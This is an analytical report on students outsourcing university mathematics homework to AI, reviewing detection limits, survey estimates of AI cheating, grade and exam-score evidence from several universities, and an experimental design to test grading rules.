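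The researchers had first lightly edited the answers, because the unedited ones were easy to spot. The models tended to repeat the question, add too many headings, describe their thinking before giving the solution, and break everything into bullet points. The researchers removed these features without changing the mathematics. A student could do the same in a few minutes, and one who copies the solution by hand will do most of it without trying, since hardly anyone bothers to copy all the headings. Walker and colleagues relied on hand-copying and describe the resulting scripts as practically indistinguishable from students' work, though they didn't test whether markers could identify them.

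The ETH result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers asked for the graders' impressions afterwards instead of asking them to sort AI submissions from student ones. Sorting would have shown how much AI work the graders caught and how many honest students they wrongly suspected. Each exam also had only two AI submissions among more than 120 from students, so a grader who wasn't looking for AI had little chance to notice a pattern. Some students may also have used AI, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart.

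People are sometimes better at spotting AI's work in other subjects. Ding and colleagues cite a study by Yeadon and colleagues in which human evaluators could still detect it in physics coding assignments. Writing a program involves many small choices, such as how to name variables and where to put comments, and writing a ten-line proof involves far fewer.

The human judges in *Beyond Benchmarks* found GPT-5.4's proofs clear, precise and easier to follow than those of other models. Newer models' work is probably harder to recognize by style alone, but easier to recognize when it comes from a student who wrote three confused lines on the last quiz. An instructor with 20 students might notice the mismatch, but a grader with 200 scripts and no quizzes to compare them with probably won't.

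### Why AI detectors struggle with proofs

AI detectors are supposed to replace such impressions with a measurement. Some use a language model to calculate how predictable each word is, given the words before it. AI tends to choose likely words, so these detectors treat highly predictable text as evidence of AI. Developers train other detectors on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. Both methods work best on long passages that could have been worded in many ways.

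Proofs give detectors much less evidence of who wrote them. "Let ε > 0. Then there exists δ > 0 such that" appears in many correct solutions, and almost all of it is predictable after the first few symbols. A detector that looks for predictable text may therefore flag honest students who have learned to write like their textbook. Formulas are even less informative, because a student and an AI that correctly differentiate x² sin x will both get 2x sin x + x² cos x.

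Handwritten homework is also harder to check with a detector because someone first has to convert it to text, and software that reads handwritten mathematics can introduce errors. The student may have changed some of the wording while copying the AI's answer.

Detectors have had some successes, including one involving a colleague of Borcherds. In August 2026 Zvezdelina Stankova, a mathematics professor at Berkeley, published a 2,000-word op-ed in the San Francisco Standard about students who arrive without basic algebra. According to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Does Using AI to Edit an Op-Ed ... Undermine the Argument?* (2026), journalists at The Daily Californian thought the language sounded like AI. They ran the op-ed through the detector Pangram, which labeled 33 percent of it as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Stankova then confirmed that she had used AI to help edit the piece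 and find documents, but said her team had done all the analysis. She estimated the total effort at several hundred hours, including about 80 of her own.

Pangram correctly detected that AI had played a part, but it had 2,000 words of ordinary prose to work with, and the journalists were already suspicious. Its label also did not distinguish text that AI writes from text that AI polishes, a difference that matters a great deal when a student faces a penalty. Stankova confirmed that AI was involved, whereas a student accused of cheating has good reason to deny it, guilty or not. One correct result also doesn't show how often a detector flags honest writing, because such errors rarely make the news.

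### How false alarms add up

Even a fairly low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when students hand in work every week. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of honest problem sets, and that each result is independent. This rate is illustrative and was not measured for Pangram or any other detector. An honest student's chance of getting through ten problem sets without a flag is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the student has about a 40 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once during the course.

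In a class of 100 honest students, about 40 would have to defend themselves at some point. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent, about 10 would.

The instructor could wait for three flags before accusing anyone. With a 5 percent false-positive rate and ten problem sets, this cuts an honest student's risk of being accused to about 1 percent, though it also lets off students who outsource only once or twice. But this assumes the flags are independent, which they probably aren't. If a detector flags a student's tidy style as AI in September, it is likely to do so again in October. In the extreme case, the same five honest students out of 100 are flagged every week and look guiltier each time.

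### What a whole class can reveal

An instructor who can't tell whether AI wrote a single script may still find signs of it by comparing the whole class's scripts. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, where each proof builds on earlier results. In the results they cited, the AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs. This held across separate runs and different models, so students who used different chatbots might still hand in similar arguments.

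Applying this directly to homework would be risky. Students in the same course hear the same lectures and read the same textbook, so their proofs also resemble one another, and may be much more alike than proofs by people with different training. To know whether similar proofs point to AI, an instructor would need to compare AI's proofs with those of honest students in that course.

An unusual argument that many students share is better evidence of AI use, and arguments of this kind revealed it in an exam at Brown University. If one student in 50 would think of a certain odd proof alone, you would expect to see it about once in a class of 60. If 20 students submit it, most of them must have had a common source. That source could be a chatbot, but the instructor would have to rule out a website, a study group or a hint from a teaching assistant.

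Even if the source was a chatbot, one of the 20 students may well have found the proof honestly, and nothing in the scripts shows which one. An instructor who penalizes all 20 therefore risks punishing an innocent student. The instructor can fairly use this kind of evidence to change the rules for the whole class, as Borcherds did.

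## Surveys of how many students use AI for coursework

Surveys of many thousands of students clearly support Borcherds's claim that AI use is widespread. They are much less clear about how many students hand in AI's work. Estimates run from under 10 percent to about 25 percent, depending on who asked and how, and none is specific to mathematics homework.

### The study of 95,000 students

The largest survey appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov, the Berkeley researcher who also studied grade inflation, and his colleagues used answers from more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 US public research universities. Greenwood, writing about Borcherds, reports that 37 percent of the students used generative AI at least monthly and 9 percent used it to cheat.

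Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for UC Berkeley, gives the second figure as 9 percent of the students who used AI, and only about two thirds of the sample did. On that reading, about 6 percent of all the students surveyed cheated with AI. Among students who used AI daily, 26 percent cheated with it, compared with 7 percent of those who used it monthly. Chirikov said he doesn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more often.

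Students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) cheated with AI less than other students did. Women, low-income students and students from underrepresented racial groups were less likely than others to use AI at all.

These answers date from the spring of 2024, two years before publication, and Chirikov said the survey feels like it's "from a past life already." The delay matters a great deal for mathematics because OpenAI's o1-preview, the model that passed the ETH take-home exams, did not come out until that September. A student who wanted full marks for a set of proofs in early 2024 had much less to gain from giving them to AI than a student has now.

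Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell, who study biology education at Arizona State University, also argue in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026) that the study's definition of cheating misses questions with one correct answer, which make up most of the assessment in large biology courses. The study counted students as cheating if they had submitted AI-generated content as their own work, knowing that this might not be allowed. Chan and Brownell say this covers essays and lab reports. Measured cheating rates could then differ between academic subjects only because their assignments differ.

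They may be overstating this, since a student who copies a chatbot's full solution to an integral has submitted AI-generated content by any ordinary definition. But a student who types "42" into an online homework system might not think of it that way, so the low STEM figure is weak evidence that mathematics students are more honest than others.

### How students can admit cheating without identifying themselves

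Chirikov's team asked about cheating indirectly, to make it easier for students to answer honestly. One well-known way to do this is the list experiment, which Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used on British undergraduates in August 2024. It works like this:

1. The researcher splits the students into two similar groups.
2. One group, of 616 students in Newton's case, sees six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading."
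3. The other group, of 640, sees the same six statements plus a seventh, which says that the student used AI tools to cheat on a university assessment in the last 12 months.
4. Students in both groups report only how many of the statements are true of them, and not which ones.
5. The researcher subtracts the first group's average from the second's.

Suppose the first group averages 2.50 true statements and the second averages 2.72. The harmless statements should be true about equally often in both groups, so the extra 0.22 comes from the seventh statement, and about 22 percent of students cheated. (The averages are invented, but 22 percent is what Newton found.) A student who answers "3" doesn't reveal whether they cheated, because nobody can tell which three statements were true. An answer of "7" would reveal it, so Newton combined that answer with zero as "0 or 7."

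Newton also asked the first group outright whether they had used AI to cheat. Only 8.9 percent said yes, and another 9.4 percent said they had used AI but didn't know if it was cheating. The gap between 8.9 and 22 percent suggests that many students conceal cheating even in an anonymous survey.

The protection makes the estimate imprecise, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. Newton's standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 35 percent, and its lower end is close to the figure from direct questioning. The gap is more believable because *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) had found nearly the same one among Vietnamese undergraduates, with 9.6 percent admitting to cheating when asked directly and 23.7 percent in a list experiment.

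Indirect questions still miss students who don't think they did anything wrong. Chirikov told Kapoor that his figures are conservative partly because students had to recognize that their use of AI wasn't allowed. Many students wouldn't have recognized this. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports a survey of young Americans conducted for the research organization RAND in December 2025. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports that only 45 percent of the students in that survey said that using AI to get homework answers is cheating. The sample included middle-school pupils, so the figure for undergraduates may be different. But if it is close to 45 percent, a question that uses the word "cheat" will miss much of the behavior that worries Borcherds.

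A survey that asks about cheating can also count students who used AI only for help. Newton invited students to describe what they had done, and one who called it cheating had only asked for help when stuck and to make sure of "getting it right." Another had ChatGPT write essay plans and said this wasn't cheating. Of the 178 comments, 44 were mainly about planning or getting started, and 29 described having AI produce most of what the student handed in. Newton's 22 percent therefore estimates the share of students who think they cheated, which could be higher or lower than the share who outsourced their work to AI.

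### The newest surveys

Four surveys from 2025 make it possible to separate four things that headlines about students and AI tend to merge: using AI for anything at all, using it to study, using it on marked work, and handing in its answers as one's own.

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, has published a student survey every year since 2024. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the latest, a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, with answers weighted to match the student population. In October 2025 the pollster Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education, surveyed about 3,800 US college students. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* notes that they came from an opt-in online panel. People who volunteer for web surveys may be keener on AI than most.

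RAND surveyed 1,214 people aged 12 to 29, and MeriTalk SLG's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* gives the overall result. The news site Inside Higher Ed surveyed 1,047 students, according to Academica Group's *Inside Higher Ed survey outlines student opinions on AI*. Slashdot's *85% of College Students Report AI Use* gives that survey's main figures.

| What students reported | Share | Source |
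|---|---|---|
| Using AI this academic year, for any purpose | 95% | Stephenson and Armstrong |
| Using AI for coursework in the past year | 85% | Slashdot |
| Using AI for coursework at least weekly | 57% | Gallup |
| Using AI for homework (includes school pupils) | 62% | MeriTalk SLG |
| Ever using generative AI to prepare assessed work | 94% | Stephenson and Armstrong |
| Using AI to complete assignments entirely | 25% | Slashdot |
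| Ever putting AI-generated text directly into assessed work | 12% | Stephenson and Armstrong |

In the British survey, 94 percent of students said they had used generative AI on assessed work, but 12 percent said they had handed in its text unedited. Students picked from a list everything they had ever done with AI while preparing such work. Most of the uses they reported are ones few instructors would object to, and the most common, at 61 percent, was having AI explain a concept.

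The more worrying figure is the 12 percent who had included AI text directly in assessed work, up from 3 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Another 25 percent had generated text with AI and edited it themselves, and 17 percent had edited it with a digital tool. Students could choose more than one option, so these shares can't be added up, but at least a quarter had handed in AI text in some form. The share who consider it acceptable to include AI text directly rose from 6 to 15 percent in a year, so more students now approve of it than admit to having done it. Some of their courses allow it, so not all of this use is cheating.

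Inside Higher Ed's 25 percent is about twice the British figure and is probably closest to what Borcherds means. Its wording, "complete assignments entirely," would include a problem set, whereas a student who copies ten lines of algebra may not consider them "text," the word in the British survey. The surveys also took place in different countries. Both asked students directly, which may well produce underestimates, going by Newton's results.

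Gallup also found that 60 percent of students who use AI use it daily or weekly to check their answers on homework or classroom assignments, according to the announcement reproduced in Price (2026), *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies*. Since 13 percent of students never use AI for schoolwork, this is about 52 percent of all students. Checking answers is a good way to study if the student has already tried the problem. But where marks depend on right answers, it also raises the homework scores of about half the class compared with students who hand in their own mistakes. Borcherds's complaint about honesty therefore doesn't depend on how many students have AI do all their work.

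Prohibiting AI at best reduces its use without ending it. Of the students who said their school discourages AI, 48 percent still used it weekly, as did 27 percent of those who said their school prohibits it. The second figure may be lower because prohibition works, because students who dislike AI choose stricter schools, or because students at strict schools are more careful about what they tell pollsters.

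Results also vary a lot from place to place. The *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* at St. Olaf College, a small liberal arts college in Minnesota, found that 28 percent of students had never used AI during the school year and only 13 percent used it often or very often. By contrast, *To cheat or not to cheat?* reports on 1,045 students, 68 percent of whom used AI at least daily. In that group, 71 percent leaned toward agreeing that they would let AI complete most of their tasks. The researchers warn that these results describe intensive users, not undergraduates generally.

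### Figures for mathematics

Most of these surveys group mathematics with other subjects. At St. Olaf College, 21 percent of students majoring in natural sciences and mathematics had never used AI, compared with 48 percent of humanities majors. In the Gallup poll, students in business, technology and engineering used AI most often, and Semafor's *US college students using AI despite school restrictions* (2026) reports that 70 percent of business majors use it weekly. Students in quantitative subjects therefore seem to use AI at least as much as others, even though the *Science* study found less cheating among them.

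In the spring of 2025, Altin, Jäger and colleagues surveyed 174 undergraduates recruited from mathematics lectures at IU International University in Germany for *AI as a Study Partner in Mathematics Education* (2026). They asked which AI mathematics tools students knew and preferred, how much they used them, and how well they thought the tools performed. The results are useful for choosing an AI tutor, but they don't show the rate at which students outsource coursework to AI.

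Stephenson and Armstrong asked students whether AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject. Forty-six percent of STEM students agreed, compared with 25 percent in arts and humanities. This question bears more directly on the incentive to outsource, because in the model described earlier a student's decision depends on the score they expect AI to earn. The answers suggest that by the end of 2025 many STEM students did not yet expect a high score. Judging by the tests of AI on university mathematics, they were underestimating it. Outsourcing could increase as they learn this, even if their honesty and the grading rules stay the same.

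### The reasons students give

Among students in the Gallup poll who used AI for schoolwork at least monthly, 86 percent said that understanding complex material was a very or extremely important reason for using it, according to Price. Saving time came next at 76 percent, then improving grades at 70 percent and preparing for a career at 65 percent.

Since 76 percent of these students rated saving time as important and 70 percent rated better grades as important, at least 46 percent must have rated both as important. Borcherds's rule therefore seems to weaken the grade motive but not the slightly more common motive of saving time.

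"Improving grades" is ambiguous, however. A student who has AI explain eigenvalues the week before a supervised exam is trying to improve a grade in a way most instructors would want. In the British survey, the most common reason for using AI was to improve the quality of one's work (47 percent), just ahead of saving time (45 percent). That reason is also ambiguous, since better work could mean more learning or just a better mark. Only 19 percent said they learn more with AI than without it.

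Inside Higher Ed asked students why some of them use AI in ways that break the rules. SSB Crack News' *Inside Higher Ed Survey Reveals Student Perspectives on Generative AI* (2025) reports that 37 percent blamed pressure to perform, 27 percent lack of time and only 6 percent unclear policies. These are opinions about other people, which may make students franker but also means that many were guessing. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 college students about their own use and also identified deadlines, exam cycles and grading as pressures behind it.

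These survey results fit Borcherds's account, but they would also fit if correctness credit made hardly any difference. Students who feel pressure over grades feel it about their whole record, including exams, scholarships and graduate school. None of the published figures separates students whose homework was graded for correctness from those who got credit for completing it, so they can't show whether the second group outsourced less of it to AI.

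A survey could give somewhat better evidence of how grading rules affect AI use by asking students what they would do under different rules. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) describes a survey at Middlebury College in Vermont that asked how different AI policies would affect students' likelihood of using AI, and a researcher could ask the same about grading rules. The answers would still be predictions, and students may not know how they will behave when a problem set is due. Course records at least show what students handed in, and homework counts for more in some courses than in others, so researchers could compare records across courses.

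## Homework grades and exam scores in real courses

If many students have AI do their homework, homework marks should rise relative to supervised exam scores, and the gap should widen as AI improves. Course records, including some from mathematics, mostly fit this prediction. But homework marks predicted exam scores poorly in some courses long before ChatGPT, and harder exams or easier homework can also produce a gap.

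### Copying before AI

MIT students were copying physics homework well before chatbots could do it for them. In *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, Palazzo, Lee and colleagues (2010) studied submissions to an online homework system. According to MIT News, they developed algorithms to detect copied answers in the system's records. Students copied about 11 percent of the online problems. They copied more as the semester went on, as each weekly deadline approached, and on the later problems in each assignment.

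Most students copied less than 10 percent of their problems and worked steadily over the three days before the deadline. Those who copied more than 30 percent, whom Palazzo and colleagues called "repetitive copiers," were about three times as likely to fail the course. Copying had little or no correlation with measures of initial ability in mathematics and physics. This makes it more likely that copying itself hurt the copiers' exam scores, though students who copy may also skip lectures. David Pritchard, one of the researchers, was more certain. He called copying "a killer for the grades and a killer for the students" in Science News' *Homework makes the grade* (2010).

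After changes to the course's format and teaching, copying fell to less than 3 percent of problems, and fewer students failed. This suggests that how instructors run a course affects how much students copy, which is encouraging for Borcherds. But several things changed together, so the drop can't be credited to any one of them. In a survey, students also reported copying almost twice as much written homework as online homework, so assigning work on paper did not prevent copying even then.

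Glass and Kang (2020) followed 2,433 students in lecture courses at Rutgers University over eleven years. They matched online homework questions with exam questions about the same fact or principle, so differences in topic couldn't by themselves explain a gap between homework and exam scores. The share of students who got no benefit from answering homework questions correctly rose from 14 percent in 2008 to 55 percent in 2017. Rutgers describes these as students who scored lower on exams than on homework, and links the rise to students using smartphones for homework. Glass's explanation is that students remember an answer if they first work out their own, even if they then look up the correct one.

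The phones may not be the only cause, since much else changed between 2008 and 2017. But the 55 percent figure dates from five years before ChatGPT's release. A gap between homework and exam scores in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about AI without an earlier gap to compare it with.

### Chirikov's study of half a million grades

Chirikov had grades from before and after ChatGPT's release, and could compare courses where AI was likely to help a lot with courses where it wasn't. His data covered 507,076 enrollments in 319 courses at a large, selective public university in Texas, from the fall semesters of 2018 to 2025. Each course had more than 20 students every fall. Texas law requires public universities to post their undergraduate syllabi online.

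He used each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, to measure how exposed the course was to AI. A language model listed the tasks the syllabus required, such as "write essay" or "present findings," and counted repeated tasks once. Exposure is the share of those tasks that involve writing or coding. A course where students write an essay, give a talk, read papers, visit a museum and sit an exam would score 1 out of 5, or 0.2. The average was 0.24.

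Chirikov then estimated this equation, a method known as difference-in-differences:

share of A grades = course effect + year effect + β × (after ChatGPT) × (exposure) + error

The course effect accounts for lasting differences in how generously courses are graded. The year effect accounts for anything that changed grades in every course, such as general grade inflation. "After ChatGPT" is 1 from 2023 onward and 0 before. β is the extra rise in the share of A grades in more exposed courses, which Chirikov estimates at 13 percentage points, or about 30 percent of the 2022 average of 44 percent.

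The 13-point estimate compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks with a course that has none. For a course with average exposure, it implies a rise of about 3 points. The share of A's in the average course rose from 44 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025, which is still a lot for three years.

Most of the new A's seem to have come from students who would otherwise have received an A− or a B+. The shares of those two grades fell by 4 and 3 percentage points, while C's, D's and F's barely changed. But in Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework*, Chirikov says, "We have a C student who is now an A student." His paper doesn't support this, and its data can't be used to identify such a student because they contain only each course's grade totals.

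Grades could also have risen because AI helped students learn, or because stronger students moved into the exposed courses. In either case exam scores should have risen too, so grades should have increased even in courses where homework counts for little. Chirikov split the courses at the median homework weight, 30 percent of the grade. Full exposure raised the share of A's by only 2 points in courses below the median, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 16 points more than that in courses above it. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, with a range of about 4 to 29 points, but it is the best evidence from grade records that AI raises grades mainly through unsupervised work.

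Chirikov also checked courses with many oral presentations. AI is less help with these, so the courses shouldn't have seen an unusual rise in A's. He found no significant effect, but the estimate was 6 points with a standard error of 9, so it is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the 13 points he found for writing and coding. He also had no direct measure of how much students in each course used AI.

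### Does the result carry over to mathematics?

Chirikov's result is mostly about writing. Mathematics and computer science together made up 13 percent of the courses he studied, and he gives no separate estimate for either. Coding made up about 1 percent of the tasks in the average course, and the estimate for coding alone was 3 points with a standard error of 13, which is too imprecise to be useful.

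A calculus course with weekly problem sets and no essays probably has an exposure close to zero, which would put it in the comparison group meant to show what happens without much help from AI. If students were also using AI to do those problem sets, Chirikov's comparison would understate AI's effect. His model includes a term for how grades changed in homework-heavy courses without writing or coding, which would be the most relevant result for mathematics, but his main table omits it.

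AI could write a decent essay in 2023, but judging by the tests described earlier, it became reliable at undergraduate proofs only later. Most of Chirikov's data from after ChatGPT's release come from before students could rely on AI for correct proofs.

In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a measure better suited to mathematics: the share of each course's grade that came from unsupervised work, including problem sets. Their main analysis covers 1,391 courses at a large public university in the Midwest from 2016 to 2025. After ChatGPT, grades rose by 0.01 to 0.07 points more, on a four-point scale, in a course with only unsupervised work than in a course with none. They rule out an effect above 0.11 points. Chirikov's estimate for grade averages was 0.12, but he measured exposure differently.

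The range reflects uncertainty about the pandemic, which moved courses online and changed grading shortly before ChatGPT arrived. If the pandemic's effects had disappeared by 2023, the estimate is 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. If they fully persisted, it is 0.07, small but statistically significant. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues find an 11-point rise in the share of A's under the first assumption, close to Chirikov's 13, but only a 3-point rise under the second. They don't attribute the rise to AI, partly because A's were already becoming more common in these courses before ChatGPT.

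They are similarly skeptical of Hausman and colleagues' study of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university. It found that AI raised grades by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses graded mostly on take-home work, but the effect was not statistically significant in the strictest comparisons.

Final grades can also hide outsourcing completely. If a mathematics instructor grades on a curve that gives A's to a fixed share of the class, every student could outsource every problem set without changing the number of A's. Chirikov similarly warns in Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026) that flat grades don't prove that assessment is valid.

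Outsourcing could still change which students get the A's. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues tested for this by checking how well college entrance test scores predicted students' grades. The link had not weakened more in courses with more unsupervised work. That is somewhat reassuring, but final grades combine homework and exams, so a more direct test must examine them separately.

### Homework and exam marks in the same mathematics courses

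*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* reports homework grades and exam scores for three courses taught in 2025 at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Students did the homework unsupervised and took the midterm and final under supervision, without AI. The table shows the range of class averages, out of 100.

| Course | Homework | Midterm | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
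| Business Calculus (2 classes) | 97–99 | 90–91 | 73–76 |
| Linear Algebra, spring (4 classes) | 94–100 | 75–82 | 58–79 |
| Linear Algebra, fall (3 classes) | 91–100 | 82–87 | 49–51 |
| Calculus III (2 classes) | 97–99 | 82–83 | 53–57 |

Homework averages this high make it hard to tell students apart, whoever did the work. Homework still predicted final exam scores moderately well in Business Calculus, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.55, but less well in Calculus III, at 0.27 and 0.39. In one linear algebra class the correlation was −0.18, which the researchers call a "smoking gun" for the decay of homework's validity. They read too much into this result, because linear algebra classes typically had only 25 to 30 students, and chance can easily produce a correlation of that size in a group that small.

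In Business Calculus, the class averages fell by 6 to 8 points from homework to midterm, and then by another 15 to 17 points from midterm to final. Students had no AI in either exam, so losing access to it can't explain the second drop. The final may have been harder. Students who had relied on AI for practice may also have fallen further behind as the material built up, which would make AI partly responsible.

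The linear algebra final changed from mostly computation in the spring to mostly concepts in the fall, and the fall averages were around 50. There are no marks from before AI, so it is impossible to tell how much of any of these gaps is new.

In two of the courses, some classes submitted homework answers online and others handed in written work that a person marked. Homework averages were high in both formats, and the gaps between homework and final exam scores were broadly similar. Requiring handwritten solutions evidently didn't make the marks much more informative.

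### Signs of outsourcing and exam scores

Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, do have a baseline from before ChatGPT. They studied six spring semesters of a large C programming course at Purdue University, from 2020 to 2026 excluding 2021, all with the same instructor. They scored each student's homework for signs of AI use, such as programming features the course hadn't taught and large blocks of code that appeared almost at once, and compared these scores with the students' results on supervised written exams.

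The correlation was slightly positive in 2020, at 0.16, and close to zero in 2022 and 2023. It fell to −0.24 in 2024, −0.45 in 2025 and −0.54 in 2026. In 2026, staff reviewed the suspicious cases by hand and flagged 267 of 584 students. The flagged students averaged 61.9 percent on the exams, compared with 73.5 percent for the rest. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4 percent, while those with eight or more averaged 54.4 percent.

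This pattern would appear if outsourcing deprives students of practice, but also if struggling students outsource more and would have done badly anyway. Both are probably true. Ability hardly predicted copying at MIT, which is some evidence that weak students don't explain the whole pattern, but those were different students copying in a different way.

Mathematics instructors would have trouble repeating the Purdue study. The university's server saved successive versions of each program as the student worked on it, so staff could see when a student added a lot of code at once. Mathematics graders usually see only the finished problem set.

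Outsourcing may do less damage when students know they will soon have to explain what they handed in. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a computer science course that allowed AI and gave in-person written quizzes on the assignments. Students who reported using more AI did neither better nor worse on the assignments, the quizzes or the course as a whole. The quizzes may have pushed them to understand their own submissions. But students estimated their own AI use, and inaccurate estimates could also hide a real relationship.

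### A take-home midterm and a supervised final at Brown

In the spring of 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave the first take-home exam of his 34 years there, in an advanced course on mathematical economics. He wanted to spare students the stress of an exam room after a shooting on campus in December. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reports that the 86 students averaged 96 out of 100 on the midterm and that 40 had perfect scores. Previous midterms had averaged between 65 and 80, and Serrano had made this one harder than usual. Dozens of students submitted the same convoluted proof, although a much simpler one existed, and ChatGPT also gave the convoluted proof when the graders tested it.

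Serrano then announced that the final would be in person, and that the midterm would count only if scores on the two exams roughly matched. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. About 22 of these 27 had perfect midterm scores.

Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analyzed the published scores of the 59 students who took both exams. Their average fell from 95.7 to 48.8. Only one student improved, by 4 points. Nineteen scored below the pass mark of 40, which Serrano had already lowered.

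Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm. But the midterm and final differed in more than supervision. Students had eleven hours for a midterm designed to take two, and three hours for the final. The final also carried more weight, may have been harder, and put students back in an exam room a few months after the shooting. Enrollment had risen from the usual 30 or so to 86 after Serrano announced the take-home format, so this may have been a weaker class than in earlier years.

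Topaz and Bahl learned more by comparing each student's scores on the two exams. A harder final or a stressful room should lower everyone's score, but the students who did best on the midterm should still tend to do best on the final. When they simulated these innocent explanations, the correlation between the two exams was roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The real correlation was 0.06. They also shuffled the final scores among the students at random many times, and the real pairing showed no more of a pattern than the shuffled ones. This test would have detected a link of the expected strength more than 90 percent of the time.

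Scores on unsupervised exams normally correlate at least moderately with scores on supervised ones. Topaz and Bahl cite a study of about 2,000 students in 18 courses during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, in which the two correlated at 0.59. Those students could cheat too, but their unsupervised scores still partly reflected what they knew.

Midterm scores at Brown barely predicted scores on the final. Either widespread outsourcing to AI or a final that tested very different knowledge would explain this, and the scores alone can't show which is right. The shared proof makes outsourcing much more likely, but it doesn't establish Serrano's figure of 50, and Topaz and Bahl decline to estimate how many students used AI.

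A take-home midterm gives students more reason to cheat than a weekly problem set does, because more of the grade depends on it. The Brown scores are therefore more relevant to Borcherds's remark about online exams than to his homework rule. Serrano also changed his homework policy, and went further than Borcherds. From the next academic year, his weekly homework would not count toward the grade.

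### Failures in Berkeley computer science

At Berkeley in the same semester, 35.3 percent of students failed CS 10, an introductory computing course, and 10.6 percent failed CS 61A, the first course for most computer science majors. Dan Garcia, who teaches CS 10, points to students' reliance on AI. Other possible explanations are weak preparation, understaffing and the grading rules.

CS 10 had no supervised exams, so its students can't have outsourced their homework and then failed one. According to CS10's *Syllabus*, students took every exam at home with notes and had 48 hours to finish. They could also retake each exam twice and keep their best score on every question. Students who used AI without getting caught should therefore have done well.

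Low exam scores alone could not have made a student fail the course. Exams were worth 150 of the 400 points, and a student needed 240 to avoid an F. Someone who scored zero on every exam but got full marks on everything else would have 250 points, enough for a D. The students who failed must therefore have also lost marks on labs, projects or attendance, or received a penalty.

The course let students use AI to explain concepts but not to produce answers or code. Cheating on an exam meant an immediate F, and cheating on a project meant at least negative points. AI could therefore have raised the failure rate because staff caught students using it, even if it had no effect on how much they learned. To test Garcia's explanation, you would need to know how many F's were penalties and how many went to students who had stopped handing in work.

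The rival explanations also have some merit. The course used fixed grade boundaries and no curve, so a weaker class would automatically get more F's, though this doesn't explain why the class would be weaker. The syllabus warns that staff may not mark some late projects because there are too few graders. The weak algebra that the Berkeley mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova described in her op-ed would also hurt students in computing. Failure rates from earlier semesters under the same rules would help show whether anything had changed. On their own, the rates for CS 10 and CS 61A provide very little evidence about homework.

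### How to isolate the effect of correctness credit

None of these comparisons isolates the change Borcherds made. Chirikov's measure of homework weight comes closest, but it doesn't separate homework marked for correctness from homework that earned credit for completion. The cleanest test would randomly assign students in a large mathematics course to one of these two grading rules. Both groups would get the same problem sets, comments and supervised exams, and homework would count for the same share of the grade. Any difference in average exam scores beyond what chance would produce would then be the effect of the grading rule.

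Graders should record how many answers each student got right, even in the group where correctness doesn't count toward the grade. If credit for correctness encourages outsourcing, the group graded on it should have better homework answers but no better exam scores. If it mainly encourages careful work, that group should do better on both.

The experiment would have to be large. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is typical of the finals at Wenzhou-Kean, the researchers would need about 700 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. They would need fewer if every student alternated between the two rules from week to week and they compared scores on exam questions about the topics from each kind of week, much as Glass and Kang matched questions. But a student who gets used to outsourcing homework in one week may well do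 it again in the next.

Both groups need the same comments, because otherwise the experiment would mix the effect of the credit with the effect of the feedback. A third group with completion credit and no comments would show what students lose if a department also stops paying graders.

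## Experiments on learning with AI help

Borcherds's worry about students outsourcing homework to AI matters only if they lose something by it. Course records suggest that they do, but can't fully separate the effect of AI from the habits of the students who use it most. Experiments can, by randomly assigning some students to practice with AI before all of them take a test without it. On average, students who practiced with AI have scored slightly higher on the later test, but those who could get the answer from the AI have sometimes done worse than students who had no AI.

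### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave mathematics students two versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They first circulated the study as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, that the team ran the study because many teachers were struggling with students who copied homework answers.

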